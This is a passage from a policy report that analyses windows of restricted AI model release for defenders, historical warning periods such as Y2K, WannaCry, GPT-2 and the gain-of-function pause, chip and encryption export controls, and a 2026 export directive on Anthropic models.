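In a rough check using their results, the 24-week window improves the defender's position by 3.48 units. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6 for all 48 weeks improves it by 3.75, so the second 24 weeks add only 0.27. The table subtracts the cost of delay to give the developer's net gain compared with immediate release.

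| Cost of delay per week | 24-week window | 48-week window | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 48 weeks, narrowly |
| 0.05 | 2.28 | 1.35 | 24 weeks |
| 0.15 | −0.12 | −3.45 | Immediate release |

A planner who values early access to the model one-fifth as much as Landolt and colleagues do would double the window. One who values it three times as much would reject the 24-week window, though a shorter one might still be better than immediate release.

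The number of flaws matters nearly as much. The best window is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two, when the defender has twice as much to do but still takes only one action a week. The researchers kept the number to three or fewer so that they could solve the game. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, spread across organizations that can work in parallel, and the game's results can't be scaled up to that situation.

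The researchers tested the estimates from the language models by drawing 150 sets of weekly chances from the range of the panel's answers and solving the one-flaw game for each. Giving the defender early access to Mythos Preview was the best policy in 95% of the draws, with a median window of 12 weeks and a range of 9 to 15 weeks in the middle 80% of the draws. This is reassuring about the general policy, but the test understates the uncertainty because the five "experts" were the same model reading the same evidence and could easily share a mistake.

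Some of the game's rules also conflict with later measurements. The panel's estimate for Mythos Preview implies that the attacker needs about three and a half weeks on average to turn a fix into an attack, whereas Xiao and colleagues recorded times in hours. Landolt and colleagues find that this input has little effect on their results. But in their game an attacker can never turn a fix into an attack in less than a week, or work on two flaws at once, so they could not test what happens when an attacker does both.

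In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker also has no substitute during the window, so the defenders' advantage lasts as long as the developer chooses. In reality, open-weight models catch up in 4 to 7 months by AISI's measurements, and 24 weeks is about five and a half months. GLM-5.3's weights were public less than five months after Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview. The earlier window formula accounts for this by treating the arrival of a substitute as a random event that can end the defenders' advantage early.

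Finally, the game leaves out the pressure a deadline puts on defenders to work faster, which Arora and colleagues consider the most important effect. Its defender always works at full speed, but real defenders may delay if a restriction has no end date. A developer can counter this by announcing the end date at the start and granting extensions only to defenders who can show progress. It can also borrow the seven-day rule for flaws already under attack. If an adequate substitute reaches attackers, the developer should release the restricted model to other defenders soon afterward, because by then the restriction mostly holds defenders back.

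Landolt and colleagues say that their framework identifies a strategy, not a precise duration. The case for letting defenders go first is much stronger than the case for 24 weeks specifically.

### Where the comparison with disclosure fails

When an embargo ends well, the flaw has a fix and is much less dangerous to reveal. Releasing a restricted AI model does not become safer in the same way, because the model can keep finding flaws after defenders have fixed the first batch. In Mozilla's tests, Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. According to Silvanovich, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. Vendors also keep writing new code, which brings new flaws.

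A window could still bring lasting benefits if each model can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, because defenders could then remove most of them before release. The older evidence is not encouraging. In a 2005 article, the security researcher Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical sign that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improved software. But he was studying human researchers, who examined far less code than an AI system can. Defenders with early access can check whether the supply of flaws is limited by running the model again on the repaired program. The window is working if the second search finds far fewer flaws than the first, but if it finds as many, more time will mainly postpone attacks.

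Secrecy also works differently for software flaws and AI capabilities. Attackers who have never heard of a flaw have no reason to look for it, but a developer that announces a restricted model tells its rivals that the capability is achievable and gives them a reason to hurry.

Coordinated disclosure also needs someone who can fix the flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw in Firefox can report it to Mozilla, and Mozilla can send the fix to 200 million users. If an AI model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, no vendor can make everyone immune to it within 90 days. The developer can tell governments and DNA synthesis companies what the model can do, but it then has to base the length of the window on how long they take to build defenses.

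## Judging whether the time will be used: four past episodes

The calculations so far assume that defenders work throughout the delay, but they may put the work off. Four past episodes show what people did with a period of warning: the year 2000 problem, the WannaCry attack, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the American pause on funding some virus research. The questions for each are how much warning there was, who had to act, what they had done by the deadline, what harm followed and what would have happened otherwise.

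### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The exact deadline was known years ahead, but the US government started late. Congress held its first hearing in April 1996. In May 1997 only 21% of the critical systems at the 24 largest agencies were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors. In January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control, still had no central program for the problem, no complete list of its critical systems and no schedule. Ten months before the deadline, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* described national emergency planning as just beginning.

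The government had tightened its management by then. From May 1997 the White House budget office required quarterly progress reports, and a House subcommittee graded agencies on report cards. The Department of Energy said the report cards got senior managers' attention. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to oversee the work and told agency heads to give the work the highest priority. That October Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money and gave companies some legal protection for sharing information about their readiness. The FAA created an office to lead its preparations and was making excellent progress by September 1999. In December the agencies reported that 99.9% of their critical systems were ready.

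Little went wrong when the year 2000 began. A system that processed data from intelligence satellites was down until January 3, and a wind-shear warning system stopped for about two hours at eight sites. Medicare contractors received at least 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), estimated American spending at about $100 billion and judged it necessary.

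The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) points to places that did little to prepare and suffered little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, Eastern European countries almost ignored the problem, and many small American firms were unprepared. He argues that countries relying on older software should have had more trouble than the United States, not less. He would have prepared a few critical systems in advance and repaired most others only when they broke.

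The Senate Special Committee explains the calm abroad differently. It says late starters borrowed tools and experience from countries that had started earlier, turned their computers' clocks back, or ran services by hand. That explanation supports preparing, but it also suggests cheaper preparation would have been enough for many organizations.

Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in time. The consulting firm Gartner expected 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, when many accounting systems first had to handle the new year. No critical system was reported to have failed by then, so he puts the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 at zero. This inference is weaker than it looks, because even if three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none. By Gartner's proportions, three expected failures in 1999 would imply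 five or six more in 2000. Organizations had also been repairing their critical systems throughout the period.

His point about learning is stronger. In late 1998 analysts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 cut the estimate by a factor of at least 2,000, to 0.001%. Earlier testing could have redirected much of the money.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives to avoid blame. A manager who proposed waiting for failures had little to gain from being right and might be sued for being wrong, while a manager who overspent could credit the spending when nothing happened. Afterwards, few people had a reason to check whether the spending had been necessary. Australia's program cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the official account of it was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits. The episode is good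 evidence that governments can use a period of warning, but poor evidence of how much of the work was needed.

### WannaCry

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking files on Windows computers and demanding payment to unlock them. It spread by itself through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It badly affected England's National Health Service (NHS), though it was not aimed at the NHS. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes what the NHS had done before the attack.

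The general warnings came long before the fix, though no one could say when an attack would come. In 2014 the government told hospitals to plan their move away from Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft was about to stop updating. In July 2016 two official reviews warned the Department of Health about cyberattacks, but the department did not publish its formal response until July 2017, two months after WannaCry. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, sent alerts on March 17 and April 28, 2017, asking hospitals to install Microsoft's fix.

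Responsibility lay with 236 *trusts*, the organizations that run hospitals and other services. NHS Digital could advise them but not make them act. It had inspected 88 trusts that volunteered, and all of them had failed. The department had no formal way of checking whether anyone had followed the alerts. NHS Digital later concluded that trusts with fairly mature security had mostly followed its advice, while the vulnerable ones had not.

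WannaCry locked 34 trusts and 595 family doctors' practices out of their devices, and another 46 trusts reported disruption, often because they had shut down systems as a precaution. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, including at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer, and five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organizations reported no cases of harm to patients. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher triggered a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking more devices.

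For most trusts, 59 days was enough time. More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7, which had a fix available, and most of the infected devices were Windows 7 machines without it. Trusts could also have kept WannaCry out by managing their firewalls. Some equipment was harder to protect, such as scanners with Windows XP built in, which depended on their manufacturers for updates. Trusts could only disconnect these from the network.

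The early fix probably still prevented some harm. WannaCry used an attack tool developed by the US National Security Agency, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published on April 14, 2017. If Microsoft had learned of the flaw only then, software makers and hospitals would have had 28 days to write and install a fix. Nobody knows how many trusts the extra month protected, because the NHS kept no record of which trusts had installed the fix, and the kill switch ended the attack before it had reached them all.

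On the day of the attack, NHS England, which led the response, began requiring trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the fix or dealt with the infection. By Sunday evening, two days later, 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary fixes. Some may have installed them before the attack, so the figure may overstate what one weekend achieved. For comparison, hospitals would fix about 15% of their serious flaws in 59 days at the rate in Cobalt's data.

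### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. It released the other three in order of size, in May, August and November. OpenAI's account of the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says the delay gave the company time to study the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones, and gave everyone else time to adapt. Many academics were unimpressed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was looking for publicity.

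OpenAI used the time mainly for research, some of it with four outside institutions. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. They gave the second version 6.07 out of 10, the third 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the third, OpenAI became more willing to release it. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies.

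The defense was not ready by November. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but its own detector caught about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2 model. The gap matters because people write most of the text on a website. Suppose a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by GPT-2. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the human posts will flag 59,000 posts, 84% of them human. If both error rates were 0.1%, only 9% of the flagged posts would be human.

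OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it had seen little sign of misuse. It monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but no evidence that they were building anything. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early discussion to media coverage of the announcement, which suggests that announcing a dangerous capability can attract misusers. They acknowledge that OpenAI could not observe skilled groups such as intelligence services.

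Nobody could observe misuse of the largest version while OpenAI was withholding it, so the company had to extrapolate from the smaller ones. Extrapolating was reasonable for GPT-2 because the credibility of its text rose gradually with size, but it would be much less reasonable for a model that can suddenly do something its predecessors could not.

Other researchers caught up before the nine months were over. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he struggled with the poorly documented Google chips he had been given access to. He planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In late August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a copy of similar size that they had built at Brown University. *OpenGPT-2*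 argues that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate.

People who needed a model of that size therefore waited about six months instead of nine. If slightly less credible text was enough, they could also use OpenAI's third version, released in August. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing its release schedule to provide a test case of staged release.

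An immediate release would probably have led to much the same visible harm, since little appeared after November either. The delay mainly produced evidence about misuse, a model-sharing agreement that other organizations could copy, and some experience of discussing releases with competitors. These were useful, but they would not have protected anyone if GPT-2 had been dangerous.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

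*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that such a virus could escape from a laboratory. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

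Officials and their advisers had to use this time to write a policy. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, for recommendations. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, analyzed the risks and benefits, and the National Academies held two public meetings. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

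The board finished 19 months after the pause began, and the government took another 19 months to act on its advice. The White House published guidance in January 2017, days before a change of administration. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own framework, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause. Under the framework, a department panel had to review any project likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before NIH could fund it.

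The new process was narrow, and by 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. That could mean that such projects are rare, or that the funding agencies referred too few. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the framework gave agencies no standard for deciding when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", the condition for a review. The White House replaced the policy with a broader one in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of dangerous gain-of-function funding while officials wrote a new policy.

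Francis Collins, then NIH director, said that the pause stopped 21 projects and that NIH later let 10 of them resume, five on flu and five on MERS. Virologists complained that the pause had stopped useful work, such as developing mice that could catch MERS, which researchers need for testing vaccines and drugs. Eleven projects stopped for 38 months lost about 35 project-years of work, not counting the shorter interruptions to the other ten. Nobody has measured what that work would have produced. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had argued for limits, thought such experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for pandemics, which would make the loss small.

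No pandemic came from the paused projects, but that is almost no evidence about whether the pause was worthwhile. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory-year of work on highly dangerous, contagious flu carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. If all 35 project-years had carried that risk, the pause would have avoided a 0.35% to 3.5% chance of a pandemic. Even without the pause, there would have been at least a 96% chance that these projects caused no pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiment, calculated a far lower risk. The case for the pause depends on which estimate is right and on how many people a pandemic would kill.

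### What separated used time from unused time

The four episodes suggest several features to look for before imposing a restriction.

| Feature | Year 2000 | WannaCry | GPT-2 | Gain-of-function pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | Yes, and nobody could move it | No | Set by OpenAI, which could move it | No end date |
| Someone in charge | Yes, from 1998 | 236 trusts, with no one checking them | OpenAI for the research, nobody for the defenses | Advisers for the advice, with no deadline for officials |
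| Money available | Emergency funds from October 1998 | Free fix, but costly old equipment | OpenAI's and its partners' own resources | Enough for the studies |
| Visible progress | Quarterly percentages | None before the attack | Test results, but no required level | Published advice, but no schedule |
| Result | Work finished, perhaps at excessive cost | Many trusts unprotected | Useful evidence, weak defenses | A narrow policy after 38 months |

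A *known date* helped but was not enough. Every agency had the same year 2000 deadline, and the FAA was still badly behind with less than two years left. Having no date seems to have been worse. Trusts could always put off Microsoft's fix for another week, and the officials responsible for the research pause could spend 19 months on advice they already had. Both delays support the earlier suggestion that a developer announce a restriction's end date at the start.

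*Someone in charge* is the factor that best fits the episodes, provided that person has authority over the people who must do the work. The FAA caught up after it gave one office the lead. Every NHS trust had someone responsible for its computers, but no one above the trusts both checked their repairs and had the power to order repairs. In the GPT-2 and pause episodes, capable people were in charge of studying the problem and completed their studies, but nobody was in charge of turning the results into defenses by a set date.

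The role of *money* is harder to judge. The emergency funds for year 2000 repairs arrived 15 months before the deadline, after agencies had made progress. But the council's chair said the funds paid to fix problems discovered late, and the Treasury Department said it could not have finished some critical systems without them. Money was not the main obstacle for most of the infected NHS devices, because the fix already existed. It is likely to matter more when a defense requires buying something, such as new scanners or respirators.

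*Visible progress* worked when somebody faced consequences for falling short. Agency heads had to answer to Congress for the percentage of their systems that had been repaired for 2000. But OpenAI measured its detector, published the shortfall and released the model anyway, for other reasons. A restriction meant to end when defenses are ready should therefore state in advance which measurement counts and what happens if defenders miss the target. The measurement can also be wrong. Agencies reported their own readiness, and the percentage of systems repaired does not show how much harm the repairs prevented.

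*Blame* may explain as much as any of these. Before 2000, managers expected lawsuits if their systems failed. NHS Digital found that trusts had generally not seen cybersecurity as a risk to patients, so their managers had less reason to fear the consequences of waiting. Blame can also give officials a reason to let a restriction continue when nobody is using the time. An official who ends a restriction early may be blamed for an accident, while few people will notice the research that a longer restriction prevents.

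These inferences are weak because four episodes cannot separate the effects of five features, especially when the year 2000 episode had nearly all of them and WannaCry had few. If two episodes count as successes and two as failures, a feature unrelated to success, with a 50% chance of being present in each episode, would match all four results one time in 16. Someone who tried ten such features would have a 48% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

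The four episodes are also a selected group, all famous and well documented, and whoever filled in the table knew how each one ended. The quiet start to 2000 may reflect good preparation or a small problem, and GPT-2 may have done little harm because it was not very useful to criminals. Only WannaCry involved attackers actively looking for a way in, and defenders in the current case, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, must expect such attackers too.

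Changes within an episode are better evidence than comparisons between episodes, because more stays the same. The FAA had the same deadline and much the same systems before and after it put one office in charge. But the approaching deadline and pressure from auditors could also explain some of the improvement.

A planner can still use the features to check an estimate of the deployment rate μ. The safest starting point is the rate the same defenders achieved last time. If a ministry hopes that hospitals will repair their systems twice as fast during a restriction, it should be able to name the person who will enforce this, the deadline, and the figures that will show whether the hospitals are on schedule. Otherwise it should calculate the restriction's value at the old rate.

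## Comparing with export controls

The United States has required licenses for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls have leaked from the start, and their supporters mostly defend them as a way to preserve the American lead. Shortly before they began, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said the country had to keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. After four years of rules, smuggling and measurement, the controls are the best record of how the effects of a leaky restriction on AI change over time.

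### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, requires a license to ship chips above a set performance limit to China. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The main limit has been 4,800 since October 2023.

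The controls also apply to foreign factories that use American tools or software, so TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needs a license to make AI chips for China's Huawei. BIS also restricts sales of advanced chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip. Limits on finished chips affect Chinese developers quickly, while limits on machines and memory slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

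Nvidia repeatedly designed chips that stayed just under the limit. The 2022 rule counted the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. BIS closed that loophole with new rules, summarized in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for the H20 too, and in July it relented.

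In January 2025, the Biden administration tried a much broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip sales worldwide and the weights of advanced models (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and it stopped enforcing the new requirements (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026).

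The Trump administration then loosened the limits on chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider, case by case, sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. The head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

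Most of those chips have not arrived, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and has withheld approval for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped shipping them. The dispute over chips was still open after Trump and Xi met on November 19, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

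That week BIS also tightened the rules on renting advanced chips in other countries' data centers, which Chinese companies could generally do legally. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a new rule that makes data centers check who owns their customers. It also requires licenses for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. According to BIS, the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the agency announced that it would.

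### How many chips China got

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. It estimates the total in two ways. The first adds up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this figure for false allegations, then raises it, assuming that journalists and the authorities had found 10% to 80% of all smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one sells.

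The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the same cases appear in both methods, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

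Customs records provide a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In the largest American prosecution, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the estimated total. Chips also reach China by other routes. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to trace restricted chips to universities and research institutes.

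China's total AI computing power can also be estimated from the smuggling figures. Epoch AI puts the known smuggling cases at a quarter of the computing power China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources. Adding the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents gives a total of about 1.9 million at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock, so the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents and China had 8% to 9% of them.

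By a rough calculation, the controls may have set China's stock of AI computing power back by five months to a year. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and a few other restricted countries had supplied 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. If China had held 20% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, it would have had 4.4 million H100-equivalents, about 2.3 times the actual figure. If the stock doubles every ten months, as it did in the early 2020s, that shortfall equals about a year of growth. With a 12% share instead, the shortfall equals about five months. Beijing caused some of the shortfall itself by discouraging purchases of the H20 after the United States allowed them again.

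### How far Chinese chipmaking has come

Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers were likely to take about half of the country's high-end market in 2026. This is rapid substitution, but China may still have fewer chips than it would have bought without the controls.

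According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Memory is now the main bottleneck. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile is running out. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had forecast that the factories making Huawei's processors would soon stop being the constraint.

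Huawei's chips are also three to four years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects them to stay that far behind until at least 2030. Sources disagree about how good individual chips are, partly because they count different operations. Tom's Hardware places Huawei's Ascend 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200, while Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has about half the H100's performance. The chip does about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but only half as many 8-bit operations.

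Controls on chipmaking machines look more durable than controls on finished chips. A smuggler can carry a server across a border, but an advanced chip factory needs hundreds of machines, spare parts and the manufacturers' engineers.

### Why the lag in models cannot settle the dispute

Supporters of the controls point out that Chinese developers complain of a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to using less computing power in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers consumed most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research. These statements are consistent with the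 chip estimates, although a shortage is also a convenient excuse for a weaker model.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls. It cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C, then the best Chinese AI chip, performed 60% as well as an H100, and says that H200 sales would give China a far better training chip than any it already had.

Critics of the controls reply that Chinese models are only months behind, and that chip scarcity has made Chinese companies more efficient. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s and reported that the final training run cost under $6 million. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficiency gains that Chinese developers have since shared, and that stronger controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production.

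The efficiency argument is weaker than it seems. DeepSeek used chips that the 2022 limit allowed, so its success is partly evidence of a loophole. When a company publishes a more efficient method, American developers can use it too, and they have more chips to run it on. The substitution argument is stronger, because a Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has good reason to buy from Huawei. But China's government began its main chip investment fund in 2014, and its refusal to allow imports of H200s suggests that it would subsidize domestic chips even if Washington lifted every control.

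Both sides cite the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, but nobody knows how much of it the controls caused. Chinese models might have trailed anyway, because American companies had more money and an earlier start. There is also no useful baseline from before the controls, since the Epoch AI series discussed earlier begins in January 2023, three months after they began.

The lag can also stay short while the controls are working. A Chinese developer can train on the outputs of an American model, use smuggled chips, or rent chips abroad, and so match a benchmark score at much lower cost. The chip shortage would then limit things the benchmark does not measure, such as how many customers the company can serve, experiments it can run, and AI agents it can operate at once. If AI progress speeds up, the gap in ability also grows even when the lag in months stays constant.

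Changes in the chip supply would be better evidence. If some Chinese companies received large shipments of H200s and others did not, analysts could compare how quickly each group's models improved. The deliveries so far are too small for this comparison. According to AsiaOne, several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s. That is about half a percent of China's stock per company.

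### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The American government had already tried to restrict encryption, a technology that people could copy. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and the police feared losing wiretaps. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally could export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser for Americans, with 128-bit keys, and a weaker one for everyone else.

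Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, and computers soon became fast enough to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

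The controls also failed to keep encryption software inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's publishers later printed its source code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government largely abandoned the controls in January 2000.

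The controls delayed the use of strong encryption by years for many people outside the United States. But encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, so the delay exposed banks, shoppers and dissidents to anyone who could break a short key. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. At the time, breaking one of these keys cost about $100 in rented computing.

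Kapoor and Narayanan cite this episode as a warning against restricting AI. The warning applies well where the restricted capability mainly protects people, but less to a model that guides novices through making a pathogen, because hardly anyone needs that ability for defense. A model that finds software flaws falls somewhere in between, since attackers and defenders both want it.

### The June 2026 directive

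In June 2026 the government applied export controls to an AI service for the first time. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 only for selected defenders, with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26 the government let a group of trusted organizations use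 Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could write the one attack in the Amazon report.

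If Anthropic's tests are right, the directive did not delay anyone who wanted that ability, because other models offered it throughout the 19 days. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but outsiders can repeat the test on the other models. The directive would have kept a real advantage from attackers if the bypass had exposed everything Mythos 5 could do, but the government has not published evidence that the bypass did. The suspension led to a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

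The harm from the export controls was easier to see than the benefit. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a commercial product, and selected defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Some foreign defenders were still waiting for access when the controls ended.

Controlling access was much faster than controlling chips, and easier to reverse. The models went offline within hours and came back when the government changed its mind, whereas officials cannot easily retrieve a chip that has reached China. But access controls were also much cruder, because a chip seller ships to a named buyer at an address that inspectors can visit, while an online service has no delivery address to check. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that users can disguise their location, and that nothing stopped an American from forwarding the model's answers abroad.

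The legal basis was weaker too. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the letter restricted the models themselves without identifying the controlled items that their outputs might help someone make. An AI developer facing an unexplained letter cannot know which safeguards would have been enough, whereas a chip exporter can calculate a chip's score before designing it.

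The directive also applied only to one company's servers. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), but the older models that Anthropic tested stayed available.

### What carries over to restrictions on models

The chip controls show that a restriction can leak badly and still limit access. By the estimates above, smuggling increased China's computing power by about half, yet China still had far fewer chips than it would probably have bought without the controls. Smuggling didn't make up the difference because the largest developers need huge numbers of chips, and each smuggled chip helps only whoever has it. A restriction on a model can also work despite leaks when the harm depends on how many people use the model, but not when a single capable misuser is enough to cause the harm.

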